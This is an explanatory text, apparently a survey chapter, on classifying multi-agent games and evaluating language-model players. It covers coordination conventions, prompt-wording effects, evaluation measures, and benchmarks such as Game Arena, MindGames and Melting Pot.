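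Roles matter when players need to do different things. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow tunnel, and each gets 1 if exactly one waits and 0 otherwise. If both follow the same policy and go with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A rule such as "the car going uphill waits" lets them succeed every time, but only if each car can tell which role it has. Hayler and colleagues include a tunnel game in their tests and point to a 2024 video of two Waymo robotaxis that failed to coordinate.

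Some of these differences were central to an older classification by Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso (2000), who sorted systems in *Multiagent Systems* by whether the agents are alike and whether they communicate. Agents count as alike if they have the same goals, knowledge, possible actions and internal structure, even if they see different things. This scheme puts Hanabi played by two copies of a program in a different class from Hanabi played by a program and a person, while the DeepMind list distinguishes them only in its "agents plus humans" row. Stone and Veloso discuss competition and commitment within their classes rather than as separate dimensions.

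The label "communicating" also covers many different arrangements, so two experiments that share it may have little in common. For example, Huh and Mohapatra let their language-model players decide in each message round whether to write and to whom, and a separate model can change the number of rounds or add statements to the players' prompts.

### The same game in different words

Game theory normally treats the names of actions as irrelevant, but people often use them to coordinate. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a *focal point*, and language models use them too. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, models that wrote complete strategies as code independently matched A with 1 and C with 2 because of their order. They got nearly perfect scores, while traditional zero-shot methods, which ignore names, get a safer but lower reward.

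In another of their games, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow pointed at a different one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever. Either choice is sensible if the partner makes it too, but the two models fail when paired with each other.

Hayler and colleagues then changed only the wording of Cat & Dog. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B was more likely to end the game early when the game was described in German. Translation can also break a convention based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze".

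The way an experiment describes the history of play can have an even larger effect. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. With two routes available, an agent's cost is $10n + 210$, where $n$ is the number of agents on the same route. In equilibrium the agents split evenly, and each has a cost of 300. A new road then creates a third route, which combines the traffic-dependent parts of the two old routes and avoids the fixed cost of 210. An agent who switches to it from the even split has a cost of only 190. In the new equilibrium, all 18 agents take the third route, and each has a cost of 360. This increase in everyone's cost after a road is added is known as Braess's paradox.

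Across conditions, Goodyear and colleagues showed agents either everyone's routes or only their own, and either their payoff or their regret (how much more the best route would have earned). They presented the history either as a full transcript or as a summary. The table shows the average number of agents on the third route. The average in an earlier experiment with people was 14.82.

| Information about earlier rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
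|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, own payoff | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Everyone's routes, own regret | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Own route, own payoff | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Own route, own regret | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Some of these changes affect what the players know. An agent that sees only its own route and payoff can't always calculate its regret, so moving from the third row to the fourth changes the game's observations. But an agent that knows the rules and sees how many drivers took each route can calculate its regret, so the first two rows contain equivalent information. The summaries report the same results as the transcripts, although the transcripts include the agent's own earlier reasoning. Some averages are uncertain by two or three agents, but the summaries brought play closer to equilibrium in all four rows.

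### How much a richer model can absorb

One could object that these differences show only that the labels are too coarse. Hao and colleagues argue that any interaction in a multi-agent system can be written as a game in strategic form, with communication modelled as signals sent before play. If so, two different situations would always be different games in a detailed enough model.

This is right for cycles, which are already in the full payoff table, and for commitments and contracts, which we can add as extra moves or payments. It is only partly right for talk. With a message round added, Cat & Dog has an equilibrium in which Alice announces a convention and Bob follows it, and another in which Bob ignores all messages and Alice removes the wall. The larger model includes the conversation, but the players still have to select an equilibrium.

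Harsanyi's model can include unfamiliar partners by having a chance move draw the partner's type. If Alice thinks Bob will read the light as intended with probability $p$, signalling is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average, which is more than 5 if $p$ is above 3/4. The model doesn't supply $p$, so someone has to find out which conventions likely partners use. The answer for members of a Hanabi website may not hold for a board game club.

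Hu and colleagues treat the designers who choose training methods as the players. They prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that states and actions have no meaningful names. Language models see names, so they can sometimes beat the best strategy that ignores names.

The objection is weakest for wording. Including the exact text of a prompt in a player's observations makes the English and German versions of Cat & Dog formally different games, but their equilibria are the same apart from the names, so equilibrium analysis gives no reason to expect different play. Predicting the difference requires a theory of how a particular model responds to a particular text. In the routing game, GPT-4o looks far from equilibrium when its prompt contains a full transcript of everyone's routes and its own payoffs, and almost perfectly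 in equilibrium when its prompt contains only its own route and regret. A claim about how GPT-4o plays this game therefore has to specify how the game is described to it as well as the rules.

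## Choosing games and measures for a study

Researchers can use one game to answer very different questions, so a study should start with its question and choose the game afterwards. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argue that work on multi-agent learning often leaves its goal implicit, which makes results hard to compare. They separate five agendas, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can serve all of them:

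| Agenda | A question about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: use learning to calculate properties of a game | Which strategies form an equilibrium? | how much either player could gain by leaving them |
| Descriptive: explain how people and other natural agents learn | How do people change their play after a partner defects? | how well a model predicts their choices |
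| Normative: find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other | If both players use a certain rule, would either do better with another? | what other rules earn against it |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative: design agents that earn a high reward for themselves | Which program earns the most against the opponents it is likely to meet? | its average payoff against them |
| Prescriptive, cooperative: design agents that share one reward | How can two programs that both receive the total payoff learn to maximise it? | the total payoff |

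The last row keeps the same moves but changes the rewards. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each program receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is then always better, so this is strictly speaking a different game.

An algorithm can succeed on one agenda and fail on another. Fictitious play counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to their frequencies. When two copies play rock-paper-scissors for long enough, their frequencies approach the equilibrium, so the method can be used to compute it. But an opponent who knows the rule can easily beat it. For example, if the opponent has played rock twice, paper twice and scissors once, fictitious play chooses paper next, and the opponent can win by playing scissors.

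*Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (Stone, 2007) supports separating the five research agendas but argues that nearly all of them assume a game-theoretic description of the problem. In simulated robot soccer, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes a decision ten times a second. One could describe this as a game, but nobody could compute its equilibrium, and the description would barely help anyone build a good team. Stone's own players learned specific skills, such as how and where to pass. A researcher can therefore use game-theoretic labels to describe soccer without making equilibrium the goal or the measure of success.

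### Matching the measure to the setting

Five common measures suit different settings:

| Measure | What it records | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | how much a best-responding opponent could gain | two-player zero-sum games |
| Joint return | the reward that a group earns together | shared payoffs and a fixed group |
| Cross-play | results with partners or opponents from outside training | agents that will meet strangers |
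| Welfare | the total of the players' separate payoffs | mixed motives |
| Fairness | how evenly the players share the payoffs | mixed motives |

**Exploitability** measures how a strategy performs against the worst possible opponent, which it may never face. Suppose the opponents in a rock-paper-scissors tournament play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 per round against them, while the equilibrium strategy earns 0, even though always playing paper has the highest possible exploitability, 1, and the equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. Shoham and colleagues make a similar point by noting that winners of the game's world championships try to read their opponents. This evidence is weaker because the 2005 event had 495 entrants, so any one of them was unlikely to win.

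In a large game, researchers can estimate an agent's exploitability by fixing its strategy and training an opponent against it. Stone notes that Q-learning computes a best reply to an opponent whose strategy doesn't change. If training stops short of the best reply, the estimate will be too low.

Regret, the amount that a better action would have added against the same moves, can also mislead when the opponent adapts, as in this game from Shoham and colleagues, with the row player's payoff first:

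| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player in both columns. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player settles on Left, and the row player gets 2 per round. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and the row player gets 3. Always choosing Down still scores better on regret, because it has no regret against Left, while Up has a regret of 1 per round against Right, where Down would have earned 4.

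**Joint return** measures the group's performance, not each agent's contribution. If two cooks deliver 20 dishes but one would have delivered 20 alone, both still receive the full score. Researchers can check for this by replacing each agent in turn with one that stands still.

**Cross-play** scores depend on which partners are in the pool. In Cat & Dog, suppose nine of ten partners read "light on" as "cat". An agent that follows the same convention averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, more than the 5 it would get by removing the wall. If nine of ten partners follow the opposite convention, the same agent averages −8. A high average may therefore show only that the agent shares a convention with most of the pool. Reporting the score for each partner would reveal this.

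**Welfare** can change while the players' incentives stay the same. Gemp and colleagues describe work on the *price of anarchy*, which compares the welfare players could achieve through perfect coordination with the welfare self-interested players get at an equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, these totals are 6 and 2, a ratio of 3. If every player also receives a fixed payment of 10, the totals become 26 and 22 and the ratio falls to about 1.2, although the players have the same reason to defect and still lose 4 in total by doing so.

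A measure of **fairness** can give a higher score to an outcome that is worse for everyone. If both players always defect, they get 1 each. Under the unequal arrangement described earlier, in which one player defects every second round, they average 4 and 1.5. Both players are better off under the unequal arrangement, but mutual defection scores higher on an index of equality. Reporting each player's payoff alongside the index shows this.

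### What labels reveal about coverage

A classification also helps to show which settings a field neglects. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by whether they studied conflict, mixed motives or common interest. They then checked which of these papers other researchers cited. Among citations of multi-agent work, the share that went to papers on conflict was:

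| Citing papers | Share going to papers on conflict |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

Machine-learning researchers cited work on pure conflict at least five times as often as economists did, relative to all their multi-agent citations, though most of their citations went to other kinds of work. The count classified papers by keyword, which is a crude method, so the comparison between fields is more reliable than any exact percentage. It also dates from 2020, before language models were commonly used as players.

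Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two-player zero-sum games were popular because they are tractable. A gap in coverage is not necessarily a mistake, since some combinations of labels are hard to study and others may be of little use. The reason for filling a gap has to come from the research question, for example that the agents will have to negotiate with several parties after release.

Dimensions can also help organise new tests. In *Ludii as a Competition Platform*, Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019) proposed competition tracks that combine properties such as hidden information, chance and the number of agents. They also wanted to vary whether an agent receives the rules, whether it can simulate future moves and how long it may practise. Each of these conditions can change the result, but none is in the DeepMind list. Game-playing programs were specialists at the time, and a world-class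 poker program could not be expected to play good chess. Today the same language model can play both, so researchers can compare its results across kinds of games.

### Game Arena

Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, makes such comparisons on a large scale. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report 147,015 matches among 39 language models in ten games:

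| Sides | Payoffs | Information | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players | competitive | perfect | chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action |
| 2 players | competitive | imperfect | heads-up no-limit poker, Dark Hex |
| 2 players | mixed-motive | imperfect | Bargaining |
| 2 teams of 2 | shared within a team, competitive between teams | imperfect | Word Association, Coin Game |

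No game in the table has three or more independent sides, and none combines mixed motives with perfect information. In the team games, copies of one model fill both seats on a team, so no model has to work with a different model. Plomecka and colleagues call for more multi-party, mixed-motive and imperfect-information games.

The way a platform scores matches can change whether a game is competitive or mixed-motive. In the Coin Game, each team collects coins on its own board and can't affect the other team's board. The match is competitive only because the platform compares the two scores afterwards. In Bargaining, two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing how much the other values them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. This is a mixed-motive game, but the leaderboard records each match only as a win, draw or loss. If the player with more points counts as the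 winner, the game is purely competitive for rating purposes. A deal worth 6 to one player and 8 to the other is then a loss for the first player, who could have had a draw by refusing it.

To combine the games, Plomecka and colleagues give each model a rating $R$ such that model $i$ beats model $j$ with an estimated probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

They give every game the same total weight, however many matches it has. In an early snapshot with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3, which implies that Opus 5 should win 50.5% of the time. Their direct matches looked very different:

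| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Chess and Dark Hex are exceptions to the pattern of Opus 5 doing better with perfect information and Sol with hidden information. Sol won every chess match, and Opus 5 led 25–15 in Dark Hex, although that lead could be due to chance. Opus 5 also wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, while Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. The results may therefore reflect how much each model reasoned in each game as well as its ability.

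The near-tie was temporary. After 16 newer models joined the pool, Opus 5 had a rating of 248.2 and Sol had 221.8, though neither model had changed. GPT-5.5 also dropped, from 310.6 to 283.6. These ratings measure strength relative to the pool, so a falling rating doesn't mean a model has got worse.

Plomecka and colleagues also asked 15 AI research scientists to rate how much each game demands of six skills, on a scale from 0 to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

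| Game | Planning | Spatial reasoning | Reasoning about hidden information | Social reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Dark Hex | 4.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 |

The ratings show that only Word Association depends heavily on language, a gap that the game-theoretic labels don't reveal. They also separate games with the same labels, such as poker and Dark Hex. The ratings for Dark Hex and the Coin Game are less reliable, because they come from only four and three people respectively, and raters disagreed more about these two games than about any others.

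The researchers then combined the skill ratings with the match results to give each model a skill profile. Opus 5 scores higher on planning than Sol, even though it lost all eight of their matches in chess, the game with the highest planning rating. The profile averages over games, so it can hide an exception like this.

The choice of games also affects the budget. Poker is expensive because luck strongly affects the results, so each match has 100 hands and each pair of models may play up to 200 matches, compared with 40 in chess. A poker match cost about $35 in model fees and a Bargaining match about $0.56. Poker accounted for a fifth of the matches but almost three quarters of the $1.44 million total.

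To limit the cost, the platform schedules fewer matches for a pair of models once confidence in which is stronger exceeds 95%. Plomecka and colleagues tested this rule on a chess tournament in which 18 models had already played all 6,120 matches. With the rule, 24% of the matches were enough to put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. This is strong evidence for chess, but they could not run the same check for the other nine games.

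### MindGames and Melting Pot

MindGames, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, fills some of Game Arena's gaps. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), its organisers chose four games that differ in information and incentives. Melting Pot, the collection that includes the apple and mushroom worlds described earlier, covers more of the mixed-motive class. Its designers test agents alongside others they never met in training, and score the tested agents by their average reward.

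| | Game Arena | MindGames | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sides | 2 | 2 or 3 | often more, for example 7 in Commons Harvest |
| Payoffs | mostly competitive | one two-player contest, one three-player dilemma, two team games | many mixed-motive games |
| How agents act | moves written as text | text, with free conversation in two games | movement in a simulated world |
| Score | rating based on wins, draws and losses | rating based on match results | average reward of the agents under test |

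The team games in MindGames are Codenames, which resembles Word Association, and Secret Mafia. In Secret Mafia, six players have secret roles. Two of them are the mafia and try to eliminate the other four, who try to identify the mafia. These six players form only two sides, which leaves the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma as the only game in MindGames with more than two independent sides.

The scoring of that game changes its incentives. The players collect points over several rounds, but at the end whoever has the most points receives +1 and everyone else receives −1. If all three always cooperate, they tie and each gets +1, and the same happens if all three always defect. The points in each round follow a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the final reward gives the players no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A high rating therefore does not show that an agent is good at achieving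 cooperation.

In the final stage, half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid move. Opponents made errors in 129 of the 130 games played by the top agent in the small-model division, and those errors led to forfeits in 61. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking largely reflects which agents survived while others failed. It suggests interpreting a ranking this way if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the games that end early typically last less than half their normal length.

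The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors. Its moves are simple, but the software also replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". Anyone who uses these data to measure cooperation should check the agents' original text, because some of the recorded cooperation may come from invalid moves. Comparisons between games can also reflect differences in error handling rather than strategy.

Melting Pot's score counts only what the agents under test earn, so they can score well by exploiting the others. A study of cooperation would also have to report what the other agents earn.

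### From 192 cells to a useful comparison

Two of the seven axes in the DeepMind list describe who plays and where the ideas come from. The other five have 4, 3, 2, 4 and 2 values, for the number of players, payoffs, states, time and observability. That gives

$$4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 192$$

cells. A researcher might hope to put one game in each cell and compare the results, but some cells make no sense. Perfect information requires players to move one after another, so it can't be combined with a one-shot game in which everyone acts at once. This rules out 24 cells. It also can't be combined with an infinite population that acts simultaneously, which rules out another 18 and leaves 150.

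Other combinations are possible even though they look impossible. For example, a one-shot game can have continuous states, although nothing changes during play. In a sealed-bid auction, the state can include how much the item is worth to each bidder, which can be any amount of money. The remaining cells also overlap. A game with 1,000 players, for instance, fits both "more than 2" and "many".

It is usually better to choose a few games that differ only in the dimension of interest than to cover every cell of the classification. With one game per cell, a study could not separate the effect of the labels from the peculiarities of the game. Even without poker, Game Arena spent an average of about $44,000 per game. At that rate, a study with two games in each of 150 cells would cost around $13 million.

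Suppose the question is whether hidden information makes language models play worse. Comparing chess with poker can't answer it, because too much else changes:

| | Chess to poker | Hex to Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes hidden | the opponent's cards | the opponent's stones |
| Chance | a shuffled deck is added | none in either game |
| Goal | from checkmate to winning chips | the same |
| Actions | from moving pieces to betting | placing a stone in both games |
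| Length of a Game Arena match | from about 42 to 258 decisions per player | similar, apart from failed attempts |

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In Dark Hex, a player discovers an opposing stone only by trying to place one on the same cell. Game Arena includes Dark Hex but not ordinary Hex, so a researcher who wanted to compare the two would have to add Hex.

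Comparing Hex with Dark Hex is still imperfect, because models' training data probably contains much more about Hex and the prompts would differ. Researchers can reduce both problems by using the Dark Hex rules and prompt in both conditions and listing the opponent's stones in only one. Each pair of models should also play every match twice, switching who goes first, because the first player won 61.6% of Dark Hex matches on Game Arena.

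If two models play each other at Hex and Dark Hex, their win rates add up to 100% in each game, so the average is always 50%. Such matches can show whether the ranking of models changes when the stones are hidden, but not whether all models play worse. Measuring that requires a fixed opponent, such as a program that plays an equilibrium strategy on a small board. An equilibrium player would win half its matches against this program when they alternate seats. A model that wins 40% in Hex and 30% in Dark Hex therefore falls 10 points short of equilibrium play in Hex and 20 points short in Dark Hex.

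Hidden information may also have a different effect when payoffs change. Suppose Alice sees how a coin lands and shows Bob a red or a blue card, and Bob guesses heads or tails. Under shared payoffs, both get 1 if Bob is right. Under opposed payoffs, Bob gets 1 if he is right and Alice gets 1 if he is wrong. This is how often Bob can be right in equilibrium:

| | Bob also sees the coin | Bob sees only the card |
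|---|---|---|
| **Shared payoffs** | 100% | 100% with an agreed code, 50% without one |
| **Opposed payoffs** | 100% | 50% |

The players, actions and length are the same in all four versions. Hiding the coin does not lower Bob's success rate if he and Alice share payoffs and a code, but halves it if their payoffs are opposed. A researcher who studied only the first row could therefore wrongly conclude that observability hardly matters. To detect an interaction like this, a researcher has to vary both dimensions together.

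### What a result in one cell supports

A single game can disprove a claim about all games of a kind, such as the claim that a method works in every two-player zero-sum game. A mathematical proof can show that a claim holds for every game that meets the proof's assumptions. An experiment showing that a method works well in one game supports a much narrower conclusion, because games with the same labels can differ in their cycles of strategies, their conventions and even their wording.

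The five board games with perfect information in Game Arena have the same labels on all five dimensions. Gemini 4 Carbon came first of 39 models in chess, checkers, Four in a Row and Lines of Action, but last in Dots and Boxes. It wrote more per turn in Dots and Boxes than in any other game, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, though a technical problem such as running out of time could explain the result. A researcher who tested only Dots and Boxes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other four games, and vice versa.

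Testing several games helps, but less than one might expect. A method that fails in 45% of the games in a cell would still succeed in all of five randomly drawn games about 5% of the time, so five successes can't rule out a failure rate of that size with 95% confidence. Real studies provide even weaker evidence, because researchers choose games that are famous, easy to run or already programmed.

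A correct analysis of a game can still fail in the situation the game represents. Many people regard game theorists' advice to the US government on radio spectrum auctions as one of the field's great successes. Stone points out that the designers had to simplify the problem, and that bidders repeatedly exploited the resulting rules. Bidders in the real auctions had options that the simplified model left out.
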